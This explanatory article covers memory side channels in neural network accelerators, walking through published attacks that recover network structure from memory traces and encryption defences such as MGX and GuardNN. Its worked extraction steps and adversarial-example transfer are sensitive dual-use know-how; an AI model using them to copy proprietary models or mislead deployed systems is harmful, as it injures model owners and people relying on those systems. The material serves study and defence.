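# Protecting neural network accelerators against memory side channels with hardware and compilers

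## Accelerators, feature maps and what an observer of memory can see

A neural network accelerator is a chip, or a block on a larger chip, built to run neural networks. Manufacturers often call it a neural processing unit, or NPU. Phones, cameras, cars and data centres use accelerators mostly for inference, the phase in which a network with fixed weights computes answers for new inputs.

The accelerator does the arithmetic, but most of the data does not fit on it, so weights and intermediate results usually sit in a separate memory chip (DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers) and travel over a bus. Anyone who can watch that traffic can record a memory trace, which shows which addresses the accelerator reads and writes, how many bytes it moves and when. Encryption hides the values but not the access pattern, which follows from the shape of the network. Security researchers call this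 kind of indirect leak a side channel.

Most research on this leak studies convolutional networks, the type used for image classification in the 2010s, and most of it uses simulators rather than commercial chips.

### One convolutional layer

A convolutional network is a chain of layers. Each layer reads one feature map and produces another. A feature map is an array of values with a height, a width and a number of channels. The first layer reads the image, which has three channels if it is in colour. Later feature maps have dozens or hundreds of channels.

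A filter is a small block of trained weights with as many channels as the layer's input. The accelerator lays the filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the value under it, and stores the sum of the products as a single output value. It then moves the filter to the next patch and repeats. Each filter produces one output channel, so a layer with 64 filters produces a feature map with 64 channels.

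Seven numbers describe the layer:

- H, W and C, the height, width and channels of the input feature map
- R, the height and width of a filter, which is normally square
- K, the number of filters and so of output channels
- S, the stride, or how many positions the filter moves at each step
- P, the padding, or how many extra values surround the input on each side

Using c for the input channel and i and j for the position inside the filter, Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, define the computation in a form equivalent to this one:

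O[k][y][x] = B[k] + Σc Σi Σj I[c][S·y + i][S·x + j] × F[k][c][i][j]

Here I is the padded input, F the filters, O the output and B[k] a constant, the bias, that belongs to filter k. Each output value therefore takes R²·C multiplications. The output height H′ follows from the other dimensions by a relation that Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, apply to every convolutional layer:

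H′ = (H − R + 2P) / S + 1

The output width W′ follows from W in the same way. If each value takes b bytes, the three arrays that the layer touches have these sizes:

- input feature map: b · H · W · C
- filters: b · R² · C · K
- output feature map: b · H′ · W′ · K

VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, is a convenient example because all its filters are 3×3, with stride 1 and padding 1. Assuming one byte per value, an early layer and a late layer compare as follows.

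| | First convolutional layer | Twelfth convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input (H × W × C) | 224 × 224 × 3 | 14 × 14 × 512 |
| Number of filters (K) | 64 | 512 |
| Input feature map | 150,528 bytes | 100,352 bytes |
| Filters | 1,728 bytes | 2,359,296 bytes |
| Output feature map | 3,211,264 bytes | 100,352 bytes |

Feature maps account for nearly all the data in the early layer, and filters for nearly all of it in the late one. The arrays also share dimensions. C appears in the sizes of the input and the filters, and K in the sizes of the filters and the output. The output of one layer is also the input of the next. An observer who learns the sizes can use that overlap to work out the dimensions.

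A fully connected layer is a convolution whose filters are as large as the input feature map, so its output has height and width 1. A pooling layer shrinks a feature map by keeping the maximum or average of each small block. In the accelerators that Weerasena and Mishra study, a separate on-chip unit pools the convolution's output before the write to off-chip DRAM, so the array written there can be smaller than the one the convolution produced.

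### Tiles, and how often the same bytes travel

The on-chip buffer, the accelerator's working memory, typically holds a few hundred kilobytes. Eyeriss, a research accelerator that Sze and colleagues describe, has a 108-kilobyte buffer, too small for even the input image in the table. The accelerator therefore works on tiles, pieces of a feature map or of the filters that are small enough to process on the chip at once.

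To compute a layer, the accelerator first fetches a tile of filters and a tile of the input feature map. Its array of multipliers multiplies their values and adds the products to running sums. If the tiles cover only some of the input channels, the sums are incomplete, and a well-chosen schedule keeps them on the chip while the accelerator fetches tiles for the remaining channels. Once the sums include all C channels, the accelerator writes the finished output tile to off-chip memory and starts on the next.

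Neighbouring tiles overlap. To compute T rows of output, the accelerator needs (T − 1)·S + R rows of padded input, so 56 output rows in VGG-16 need 58 input rows. Two of those rows also belong to the next tile down, so the accelerator must either keep them or fetch them again.

The order of the loops over tiles matters more. Suppose an accelerator processes the twelfth layer 32 filters at a time and cannot keep the whole input feature map between passes. The 512 filters then take 16 passes, each of which reads the input again, so a feature map of 100,352 bytes causes about 1.6 million bytes of reads. With room for the whole input, the accelerator could read it once and stream the filters instead. The opposite arrangement suits the first layer, because its 1,728 bytes of filters easily fit on the chip while the image is streamed. Traffic volume, the number of bytes moved between the accelerator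 and off-chip memory, therefore differs from the size of the arrays, and an observer has to work out how much of it comes from repeated transfers.

Designers try to cut that repetition to save energy. The survey *Hardware and Software Optimizations for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks* (2020) puts the energy of one DRAM access at about a hundred times that of one multiply-and-add. Every multiply-and-add needs three reads (a weight, an input value and a running sum) and one write. Sze and colleagues calculate that AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, would need nearly 3 billion DRAM accesses per image if nothing stayed on the chip, and 61 million in the best case. A defence that adds memory traffic reduces the energy saved by keeping data on the chip.

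The accelerators described so far finish one layer before starting the next, so they write every intermediate feature map to memory and read it back. *LoopTree* (2024) models fused-layer processing, in which the accelerator instead passes each tile of one layer's output directly to the next layer and needs buffer space only for that tile. The feature map between two fused layers therefore never has to cross the bus.

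### What the compiler sets and what the hardware sets

Almost none of this memory traffic depends on the image. Accelerators don't branch on their data as ordinary programs can, and *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) describes their control over memory as regular and predetermined. A compiler can therefore plan nearly all the traffic in advance from the network's dimensions and the size of the buffer. Designs that skip or compress zeros are a partial exception, because the number of bytes they move can vary with the input.

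For each layer, the compiler chooses a mapping, which sets the tile sizes, the loop order and how data moves between memory and buffer. It also chooses a feature map layout, which sets where each feature map is stored, on or off the chip, in what order and in how large an allocation. Together, these choices determine the sequence of reads and writes the program requests, their addresses and most of the traffic volume.

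The hardware turns the requests into signals on the bus. An encryption engine scrambles the data on its way out. A memory controller queues the requests and determines when each one leaves, and other users sharing the memory can delay it. If the system has address translation, the addresses on the bus differ from those in the compiled program. Lee and colleagues note that current accelerators mostly manage memory simply, while graphics processors with protected execution already need complex translation. They expect that future accelerators might need it too. Protection hardware can also change the amount of traffic. Hardware that checks data for tampering in fixed blocks must fetch a whole block to verify any part of it, so when tiles and blocks do not line up, the accelerator reads bytes that the layer never uses.

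A compiler can try to hide the size of a feature map by allocating more space than the map needs, splitting it up, keeping part of it on the chip or adding dummy accesses (reads and writes made only to mislead). It cannot encrypt an address on the bus or guarantee exactly when a request leaves. Its compile-time choices are also the same in every run, unless it builds in a source of randomness.

Hardware, by contrast, can encrypt addresses and delay requests, but it must still fetch all the data the mapping requires. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) shows that changes in bandwidth use leaked a model's dimensions even when both data and addresses were encrypted. In the paper's defense, the hardware issues memory requests at a constant rate, and the compiler, which knows the demand in advance, chooses the traffic pattern and tile sizes that keep the delay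 low. *SESAME* (2020) goes further by generating both a tuned program and a hardware design to run it.

### The usual threat model

A threat model defines what an attacker can see and do. The reference case here is the threat model in *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024), which closely resembles those of several earlier attacks and defences.

They trust the accelerator, the main processor and its caches, and they assume a secure channel for the commands that pass between processor and accelerator. Everything in off-chip memory is encrypted, since otherwise, as Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, warn, a snooper on the bus could simply copy the model. The attacker might be the operating system, a hostile application or a person with physical access to the memory. This attacker can:

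- read every address, because addresses cross the bus unencrypted
- tell reads from writes
- count the bytes moved
- time the gaps between accesses with a precise clock
- run the network any number of times, on as many devices as needed, with inputs of the attacker's own design

The attacker cannot alter the data or the addresses, or pass off old data as new. The attacker knows the full design of the accelerator, including any constant wired into it. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system must stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. The attacker has also studied published networks and can guess which shapes are plausible.

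This standard is hard to meet, mainly because the attacker can observe repeated runs. Random noise that confuses an observer of one inference may average out over thousands. A paper that assumes the attacker sees only a single run, or doesn't know some detail of the defence, sets a weaker standard, and its results are hard to compare with the others.

Papers also differ over what the attacker sees. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* assumes that addresses are encrypted and the attacker can observe only the bandwidth. In *Neural ORAM*, the attacker is the device's legitimate user, who runs someone else's model faithfully but wants to learn how it works. Weerasena and Mishra assume an attacker with more access, who can tap the links between the on-chip buffer and the multipliers through a microprobe or a circuit hidden in the chip during manufacture. Results against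 that attacker do not directly apply to one who sees only off-chip memory. Lee and colleagues consider bus snooping inapplicable when the memory is inside the accelerator's own package, as in some data-centre chips.

The memory trace is a separate channel from the power a chip draws, the radiation it emits and the shared cache of a general-purpose processor. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues combined emitted radiation with timing to reverse engineer networks. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) used the shared cache to cut the candidate structures for one VGG network from more than 10³⁵ to 16.

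### What the structure is good for

A model includes both the network's structure (the number and type of its layers, their dimensions and their connections) and the weights that training produces. An attacker might prefer the weights, but VGG-16 has 138 million of them, whereas a typical encryption key has 128 or 256 bits, and the side channels in accelerators leak only coarse information. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason why many attacks target the structure instead.

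An attacker can use the recovered structure to copy the model. They build a network with that structure and train it until its accuracy approaches the original's, without having to find a good design themselves. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, count design work among the investments that make a model worth stealing, along with expert engineering, collecting and labelling data, and training. The structure alone spares the attacker only the design work, so the owner's loss depends on how unusual the design is.

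The copy also helps with further attacks. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a network err. An attacker with a close copy can craft such inputs on it and then use them against the original. In Weerasena and Mishra's example, someone who knows the structure of a network that flags suspicious internet traffic can shape an intrusion to pass as normal. Shrivastava and Sarangi mention changes to lane markings that are too slight for a person to notice but mislead a car's vision system.

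Other attacks threaten the privacy of people whose data trained the model. Membership inference tests whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training set. Model inversion tries to reconstruct training data from the model. Both are easier when the attacker knows the model's structure, but neither requires a memory trace, because the structure may already be published. For example, if a company ships an unmodified VGG-16, the design is already public, and a trace would only confirm which network to copy.

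## How a memory trace reveals a network's structure

Much of the later work on this leak builds on an attack that Hua, Zhang and Suh published in 2018, and Mohammadi and colleagues still present it as their representative case of an attack on memory access patterns. The attacker uses the memory trace to work out how large each array must be, then searches for layer dimensions that fit. (A second stage of the attack, which infers weights when an accelerator skips zeros, belongs with the discussion of compression.)

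### From addresses to arrays

The accelerator in this attack runs one layer at a time, so every intermediate feature map passes through off-chip memory. A read from a region that the accelerator has just finished writing probably marks the start of a new layer. Any read of an address written earlier, called a read-after-write link, also shows which layer supplied the data.

In a simple chain, each layer feeds only the next. SqueezeNet, a small image classifier about as accurate as AlexNet with a fiftieth of the weights, is more complicated. Most of it consists of eight "fire modules". In each module, one layer feeds two parallel layers, whose outputs are joined into a single feature map. An accelerator without special hardware for the module runs the three layers in turn, and the attacker sees both parallel layers read the memory region that the first one wrote. SqueezeNet also has three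 bypass paths, which add the output of an earlier module to that of a later one. To do the addition, the accelerator has to read a feature map that it wrote several layers earlier, and the attacker can identify the bypass from that feature map's address.

Next, the attacker separates weights from feature maps. Inference never changes the weights, so the accelerator only reads them. According to *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, addresses that are only read therefore hold weights, and addresses that the accelerator writes hold feature maps. Within one layer, the region it wrote earlier is the input and the region it is now writing is the output.

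Each array occupies one unbroken stretch of memory, so the attacker can measure its size from the range of addresses it covers, even when the accelerator transfers it repeatedly. In the earlier example of VGG-16's twelfth layer, all 16 passes over the input feature map accessed the same 100,352 addresses. An attacker who sees only bandwidth cannot measure arrays this way.

### From sizes to dimensions

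Suppose an accelerator stores one byte per value. The attacker supplies an image of 224×224×3 and sees the first layer read 1,728 bytes of filters and write 3,211,264 bytes of output. If the filters and the output are square, the sizes give two equations:

R² · 3 · K = 1,728, so K · R² = 576

H′² · K = 3,211,264

Eight whole-number values of R satisfy the first equation. For each one, the second equation gives the number of output bytes per channel, and the square root of that number is the output width.

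| Filter side R | Number of filters K | Output bytes per channel | Output width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 | 5,575.1 | none |
| 2 | 144 | 22,300.4 | none |
| 3 | 64 | 50,176 | 224 |
| 4 | 36 | 89,201.8 | none |
| 6 | 16 | 200,704 | 448 |
| 8 | 9 | 356,807.1 | none |
| 12 | 4 | 802,816 | 896 |
| 24 | 1 | 3,211,264 | 1,792 |

Four of the pairs fail because the output does not divide evenly among the channels. Three more would produce an output wider than the input, which would require far more padding than designers normally use. Only R = 3 and K = 64 remain, with an output 224 wide. The input and output widths then give a stride of 1 and padding of 1, since a stride of 2 would need more than a hundred padding values on each side. These are the dimensions of VGG-16's first layer.

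The attacker now knows the second layer's input, 224×224×64, and repeats the procedure. That layer reads 36,864 bytes of filters and writes 802,816 bytes. Dividing 36,864 by 64 channels gives K · R² = 576, so the candidates are the same eight pairs as before. Two of them give an output no wider than the input. One has 16 filters of 6×6 but would need 2.5 values of padding on each side, so the attacker can drop it if the padding is equal on every side. The other has 64 filters of 3×3 and an output 112 wide.

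The dimensions are still uncertain, because a layer can halve the width from 224 to 112 in two ways. The convolution could have a stride of 2, or it could have a stride of 1, with the accelerator pooling its output in 2×2 blocks before writing it to memory. Both versions read and write the same number of bytes.

Execution time can separate the candidates. The number of multiplications in a layer is the number of weights times the number of positions at which the accelerator applies each filter. A stride of 1 gives 224² positions and about 1.85 billion multiplications, while a stride of 2 gives 112² positions and about 460 million. As Liu and colleagues explain, the attack assumes that execution time is proportional to this count and discards candidates that do not fit. The assumption is most reliable when the multipliers are always busy. If a layer spends much of its time waiting for memory,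 its execution time depends less on the number of multiplications.

Some ambiguity can remain after both tests. For example, a padded 3×3 pooling window with a stride of 2 also reduces a width of 224 to 112 and adds no multiplications.

### How many candidates remain

Hua, Zhang and Suh used the memory trace to narrow AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, to 24 possible structures. These remaining candidates are the attacker's search space. Two configurations fit the first layer, and they differ only in padding and pooling window size.

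The ambiguity in the second layer is more serious. AlexNet uses 256 filters of 5×5 there and pools the result to 13×13×256. A layer with 64 filters of 10×10 and an unpooled output of 26×26×64 would have the same 614,400 weights and write the same 43,264 values. It would need only 7% fewer multiplications, and it remained a candidate. The attacker's choice for the second layer determines the third. The fourth has one possible configuration and the fifth has six, so there are 2 × 2 × 1 × 6 = 24 complete candidate networks.

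The attacker trains the candidates and ranks them by accuracy. Accuracy among the 24 candidates ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%. The real AlexNet reached 57.3% and three others scored higher, so the ranking did not identify the original. Any of the top few might still suit someone who only wants a network that performs as well.

SqueezeNet has many more layers, and training every candidate in its initial search space would have taken too much computation. Nine configurations fit the first layer, twelve fit the fire modules and two fit the last convolutional layer. Hua, Zhang and Suh assumed that all the fire modules were identical, because designers of large networks usually repeat one building block. This left only one configuration for the modules and the last layer, and therefore nine candidate networks. After three epochs (passes through the training data), compared with about 70 for the original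 SqueezeNet, the candidates already showed large differences in accuracy. The final number is small largely because of the assumption about repetition, and a network with irregular blocks could be much harder to identify.

### Counting reads inside the accelerator

An attacker who can also count reads from the on-chip buffer can rule out the rival version of AlexNet's second layer. Weerasena and Mishra do this under a threat model that gives the attacker access inside the chip.

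The accelerators studied consist of processing elements, each of which is a multiplier with a little memory. The elements form rows, and neighbours in a row can pass input values to each other. A dataflow is the rule for which values stay in the elements and which move.

In a weight-stationary dataflow, each processing element loads one weight and keeps it for every multiplication that uses it. The inputs stream past, and adders combine the products into partial sums, which travel to and from the buffer. The accelerator reads each weight from the buffer once, so the number of weight reads is R² · C · K.

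In an output-stationary dataflow, each processing element holds the running sum for one output value until the sum is complete. Each cycle, the accelerator sends the same weight to all the elements, and each multiplies it by a different input. When these sums are complete, the elements start on another tile of the output, and the accelerator has to read the weights again.

These behaviors produce patterns that depend on the layer's dimensions. For AlexNet's second layer, Weerasena and Mishra simulated a weight-stationary accelerator with four rows of twelve elements. The buffer supplied 614,400 weights. The attacker knows the input has 96 channels, so K · R² = 614,400 / 96 = 6,400. The attack starts from nine possible pairs of K and R, with R ranging from 2 to 80, and eliminates eight of them as follows.

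1. In the first cycle, the buffer supplies 40 weights and 10 inputs. All four rows share the same inputs, so each row must be using ten of its twelve elements. The accelerator places only complete filter rows side by side, so a filter no wider than ten must have a width that divides ten. This eliminates R = 4 and R = 8.
2. In the second cycle, the filters slide along and the elements pass most of the inputs to their neighbours. The buffer supplies only two new values. With R = 5, each row holds two channels, so two new values mean a stride of 1. With R = 2, each row would hold six channels and the stride would be a fraction.
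3. The pattern of input reads starts again after 27 cycles, when the accelerator reaches the next row of the output. The output is therefore 27 wide. The width equation gives padding of 2 for R = 5, but a fractional padding for every larger filter, including the 10×10 one that the attack on off-chip traffic could not exclude.

That leaves 256 filters of 5×5. As a final check, the number of partial sums written minus the number read back should equal the number of output values, and both come to 186,624.

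The output-stationary attack is shorter. In AlexNet's first layer, the elements receive 363 weights before they finish their first outputs. Each output value needs R² · C weights, and C is 3, so R² is 121 and the filters are 11×11. The addresses of the first two weight reads differ by four, so the stride is four, because the accelerator orders the weights so that neighbouring elements can reuse each other's inputs. The attacker then tries each possible padding from 0 to 10 and finds that only zero padding gives a whole number of filters, 96, for the 290,400 output values written.

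Weerasena and Mishra tested the attacks on LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2, an object detector with 23 convolutional layers. They simulated three accelerators of each type and recovered only the correct structure in every case. They got the same result on two small weight-stationary accelerators they built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can reconfigure. They collected the counts on the FPGA by adding two spying circuits to their own design.

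Weerasena and Mishra compare their single structure for AlexNet with the 24 that Hua, Zhang and Suh found in 2018. The difference comes largely from what the attacker can see, so it does not show that the off-chip trace leaks more than the 2018 work found. The attacker also has to know how many processing elements the accelerator has and how it assigns work to them. The simulations assumed connections fast enough to deliver all the data for a cycle at once, although Weerasena and Mishra argue that small corrections would handle slower ones. For pooling layers, the attack relies on typical design choices, assuming no padding and accepting the smallest window that fits the count. A defence that disguises only off-chip traffic would not hide most of the signals this attack uses.

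### Learning from a noisy trace

Exact equations only work with a clean trace, which more complicated hardware does not provide. *DeepSniffer*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues, attacked networks running on a graphics processor, where caches absorb some of the memory accesses and the software chooses among several ways to compute the same layer. An earlier account of the work, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), reports that a single convolutional layer can turn into more than ten kernels, the small programs a graphics processor runs one after another, and a typical network into 65 to 1,500, so an attacker cannot easily tell where one layer stops, let alone measure it.

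DeepSniffer recovers the order of the layers first and their dimensions last. The attacker describes each kernel by its running time, the bytes it reads and writes, and the ratio of its input to its output. If addresses are visible, the attacker also records how far back in the sequence the kernel's data came from. A classifier that used these figures to identify each kernel in isolation got about 30% of them wrong. But networks follow conventions in how they order layers. After a convolution, for example, a normalisation step or a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) is much more likely than a fully connected layer.

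Similarly, in speech recognition, a sound that is unclear by itself becomes recognisable from the words around it. Hu and colleagues used a standard speech model, a recurrent neural network followed by a decoder that searches for the most probable sequence. They trained it on 80% of a set of 8,500 randomly generated networks, validated it on the rest, and then tested it on well-known image classifiers.

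They measured accuracy with the layer error rate:

LER = ED(L, L*) / |L*|

L is the predicted sequence of layers, L* is the true sequence and |L*| is its length. ED, the edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. If the true sequence is convolution, normalisation, ReLU, pooling, and the prediction leaves out the normalisation, one insertion corrects it and the rate is 1/4. The measure covers only the types and order of the layers, so a prediction could get a perfect score of zero even if every dimension were still unknown.

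| Network | What the attacker uses | Layer error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | times and traffic volumes | 0.020 |
| VGG-19 | times and traffic volumes | 0.017 |
| ResNet-34 | times, traffic volumes and addresses | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | times, traffic volumes and addresses | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | times, traffic volumes and addresses | 0.068 |
| NASNet-Large | times, traffic volumes and addresses | 0.144 |

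AlexNet and VGG-19 are simple chains. The ResNets have bypass paths, and NASNet-Large, which was designed by an automated search, has the most complex connections of the six. Context matters most for networks with complex connections. On the random test networks, the error rate of a classifier without context rose from 0.18 for chains to 0.5 for the most complex shapes, while the full model's rose only from 0.065 to 0.104. The full model also tolerated inaccurate measurements. When Hu and colleagues increased the random error in the kernel statistics from 5% to 30%, the average layer error rate rose from 0.08 to 0.16.

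DeepSniffer uses read-after-write links to find the connections between layers. For each layer, it checks whether the layer reads any address that an earlier layer wrote. One shared address is enough to reveal a link, so the attacker can miss much of the trace and still find it. Caches can hide some of these reads, but in layers that add two branches together, more than 98% of reads missed the cache and went to memory.

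ReLU layers also missed the cache more than 98% of the time, so the number of bytes they read is a good measure of the feature map's size. DeepSniffer uses those byte counts to infer the sizes of neighbouring layers, then randomly picks dimensions that satisfy the usual equations, without trying to find the exact ones.

Rough dimensions were good enough for crafting adversarial examples. Hu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 using four substitute networks built from the recovered structure, none with exactly the right dimensions. They used the substitutes to craft examples meant to make the victim give a particular wrong answer, and 75.9% succeeded. The success rate was between 14.6% and 25.5% with substitutes from the VGG and DenseNet families or from a mixture of designs. It was 43% with other members of the ResNet family, so an attacker who only guessed the right family would still get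 a good part of the benefit.

Hu and colleagues ran the experiments on a commercial graphics processor, an Nvidia K40, and read the traffic volumes and running times from its performance counters instead of probing its memory bus. The test of random errors suggests that a less precise probe would still work, at least when its errors are random and no larger than 30%.

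## The case for encrypting the data and leaving the trace visible

Some designers encrypt everything the accelerator keeps in off-chip memory and check it for tampering, but accept that the addresses, sizes and timing of memory accesses remain visible. Hua, Zhang and Suh, who published the 2018 attack, took this approach two years later in MGX and GuardNN, which they developed with Muhammad Umar.

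The argument for encrypting only the data is that this protects what a thief would want, the weights and the inputs. The owner paid for the data and computation used to train the weights, and the inputs may be medical scans or private photographs. The network's structure is often already public, as with AlexNet, VGG-16 and the ResNets.

The trace also reveals almost nothing about the more valuable secrets, because an accelerator that doesn't skip zeros makes the same accesses whatever the image or the weights. An observer could record a million runs and learn the network's structure, but nothing about the patients in the scans. A designer who gives up on hiding the structure needs only encryption and integrity checks, and the regular schedule that exposes the structure also keeps their overhead low.

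### Counter-mode encryption and integrity tags

AES, the standard cipher, encrypts 16 bytes at a time with a secret key. If the accelerator ran the data itself through AES, it could not start decrypting until the data arrived. In counter mode, it encrypts a counter instead and combines the result, the pad, with the data by XOR, an operation that flips each bit of the data where the pad has a 1:

ciphertext = data ⊕ AES_key(address ‖ version number)

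The symbol ‖ joins the two numbers end to end. XORing the ciphertext with the same pad restores the data. The chip can compute the pad while it waits for the memory, so decryption adds very little delay.

The chip must never use a pad twice. If two pieces of data share a pad, the XOR of their ciphertexts equals the XOR of the originals, and an attacker who guesses one original can compute the other. Pads differ between locations because they depend on the address, and between successive writes to the same location because the version number goes up with every write.

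An attacker can still alter encrypted memory. To detect changes, the chip computes an integrity tag, or message authentication code, from the encrypted data, the address, the version number and a secret key. It stores the tag in memory and recomputes it at each read. An attacker without the key cannot make a matching tag, but can mount a replay attack by putting back an old block with its old tag and version number. General-purpose processors prevent replay attacks with a Merkle tree, in which tags protect the version numbers, further tags protect those tags, and so on up to a single root on the chip.

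These extra values have to travel to and from memory. SGX, Intel's protected mode for sensitive programs, keeps a 56-bit version number for every 64-byte block. According to *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), these version numbers alone add 11% to storage and bandwidth. An 8-byte tag on each block adds another 12.5%, and the tree adds more.

### Version numbers the accelerator already knows

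A processor has to store version numbers because it can't predict how often a program will write to an address. An accelerator running a neural network can predict this because it writes feature maps in a fixed order and never changes the weights during inference.

MGX uses this regularity to rebuild version numbers on the chip. One register counts the models loaded, and another counts the inputs received. All the weights use the model count as their version number. A feature map's version number is the input count followed by the number of the layer that wrote it.

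Suppose the accelerator is processing its 500th image. Layer 3 writes its output with version number (500, 3). When layer 4 reads that feature map, the control unit derives (500, 3) from the schedule instead of fetching it from memory. It does the same for a bypass that reads the map several layers later. The next image produces (501, 3), so the pad changes even if the map goes to the same addresses. If a layer writes partial results to memory before its final output, each round of writing gets its own number. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the input count, the accelerator can process 2⁵⁶ inputs before it needs a new key.

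These version numbers never leave the chip, so an attacker can't replace them and MGX needs no tree to protect them. A replayed block fails the check because its tag matches only the old version number. The tags still add traffic, but an accelerator moves kilobytes at a time, so MGX can use one 8-byte tag per kilobyte. That reduces tag traffic from 12.5% to about 0.8% of data traffic.

Hua and colleagues simulated MGX on CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator from the chip maker Xilinx, with four image classifiers. A conventional scheme with a tree increased memory traffic by 29% on average and made inference 15% slower. MGX increased traffic by 0.8% and slowed inference by less than 1%. Training was 24% slower with the conventional scheme and less than 1% slower with MGX, but these are rough estimates because CHaiDNN can't train networks. Instead, they approximated the backward pass with inference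 operations and left out the weight updates.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) protects the data even if the main processor is hostile. It restricts the accelerator to instructions that never output private data unencrypted. The untrusted processor still schedules the work and supplies the version number for each read. A wrong number produces gibberish, so a hostile processor can spoil an answer but can't read the data. Users who also want to detect spoiled answers can turn on the integrity tags.

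In an FPGA prototype without integrity checks, GuardNN's encryption reduced throughput by 0.2% to 3.1%, depending on the network and configuration. The prototype needed three AES engines to keep up with the memory. Each engine added 8.2% to the accelerator's lookup tables, the basic logic units of an FPGA, for a total of about a quarter. The overhead should be much smaller on a custom chip. Hua and colleagues estimate that enough small AES engines to match the memory bandwidth of Google's first TPU, a data-centre accelerator, would add 0.3% to the chip's area and 1.8% to its power.

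They also simulated GuardNN with integrity checks on a TPU-like accelerator, using a wider set of networks, including the language model BERT. Memory traffic rose by 2.4% during inference, against 35.3% for a conventional scheme. The slowdown is less clear, because the text gives an average of 1.05%, but the comparison table lists a factor of 1.05 for VGG-16, which the text describes as 5%. The average may also be about 5%.

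Both threat models treat the network's structure as public. GuardNN's claim to be secure against memory and timing side channels therefore covers inputs and weights, and doesn't conflict with the 2018 attack. The claim also excludes dynamic pruning, in which the accelerator skips work that a particular input makes unnecessary. In tests of one such method on ResNet-50, Hua and colleagues counted between 1.94 and 2.24 million feature map accesses, depending on the image. MGX still encrypts the data correctly in this case, but the variation in traffic can leak more than the network's structure.

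### Reducing the cost of tags and encryption engines

MGX still stores its tags in off-chip memory, and a fast accelerator may need many AES engines. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a framework that reduces both overheads.

One encryption scheme sets the size of each encrypted block according to the bandwidth the accelerator needs, and uses a single AES engine to compute one pad per block. Reusing that pad unchanged for every 16-byte segment would be unsafe because feature maps contain many zeros, and XORing zeros with a pad gives the pad itself. The most common encrypted segment in a block would therefore probably reveal the pad for all the others. To prevent this, the scheme XORs the pad with a different combination of round keys for each segment. AES already derives these keys from the main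 key, so the scheme needs little extra hardware. In estimates for a 28-nanometre chip, area and power stayed almost constant as bandwidth rose, whereas with parallel AES engines they grew in proportion to bandwidth.

Xuan and colleagues argue that each derived pad looks random, but that doesn't establish what an attacker can learn from several pads together. The difference between two pads in the same block depends only on the round keys. If the accelerator uses the same combinations of these keys in every block, an attacker could find that difference where both segments contain zeros and then apply it to other blocks. Until cryptographers have examined the scheme, it is hard to consider it as secure as ordinary counter mode.

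The framework also avoids the extra reads and checks needed when tagged blocks don't line up with overlapping tiles. Xuan and colleagues set each dimension of a tagged block to the greatest common divisor of the overlap and the parts of the two tiles outside it. In the earlier VGG-16 example, each tile has 58 input rows and shares two with the next. The greatest common divisor of 56, 56 and 2 is 2, so blocks two rows high fit both tiles exactly. The same calculation works when one layer writes a feature map in tiles of one size and the next layer reads it in tiles of another.

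The accelerator XORs all the block tags in a layer into a single layer tag, which is small enough to keep on the chip. Because XOR gives the same result in any order, each block tag also depends on the block's address, version number, layer and position. Otherwise, an attacker could swap two tiles without changing the layer tag. The result of the check arrives only when inference finishes, so the accelerator may spend the whole run computing with altered data. A cautious user would have to hold back the answer until the check result arrives.

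Xuan and colleagues simulated 13 networks on a server accelerator modelled on Google's first TPU and a smaller one modelled on a Samsung phone chip. Where a table cell has two figures, the server result comes first.

| Scheme | Data covered by one tag | Slowdown | Extra energy for memory accesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | 64 bytes | 22.0% / 21.1% | 30.8% / 29.7% |
| SGX | 512 bytes | 8.5% / 5.8% | 21.9% / 22.9% |
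| MGX | 64 bytes | 10.9% / 11.0% | 13.8% / 12.9% |
| MGX | 512 bytes | 4.3% / 2.9% | 8.9% / 9.9% |
| 2026 framework | one layer | negligible | under 1.6% |

The framework added 0.12% to memory traffic on the server accelerator and 0.03% on the smaller one, even though the simulations kept the layer tags off the chip. MGX does worse in these simulations than in its original evaluation, at least partly because its tags cover 64 or 512 bytes instead of a kilobyte. Xuan and colleagues also report an 87.6% improvement in energy efficiency. This appears to be the reduction in the energy overhead, from MGX's 12.9% to 1.6%, which would make the total energy for memory accesses about 10% lower than with MGX.

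Their threat model allows an attacker to monitor, alter and replay anything that crosses the bus, but excludes attempts to infer the network's structure. They argue that knowing the structure doesn't help anyone break the encryption without the key. This is true, but an attacker can use a recovered structure to craft adversarial examples without the key, as Hu and colleagues did against ResNet-18. Lee and colleagues also count a proprietary network's structure and weights among the assets a developer may need to protect, so a visible structure is a bigger problem for a company that has spent years on its own design.

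### Who can reach the memory bus

Another argument for leaving the trace visible is that few attackers can probe a memory bus. But an owner who encrypts memory already expects someone to reach it, and a person who can read the data on the bus can usually read the addresses too. One exception is the cold-boot attack, which Lee and colleagues describe, where someone removes the memory chips and reads the data that remains in them briefly after the power goes off. Encryption protects the weights against this attacker, who never sees a trace.

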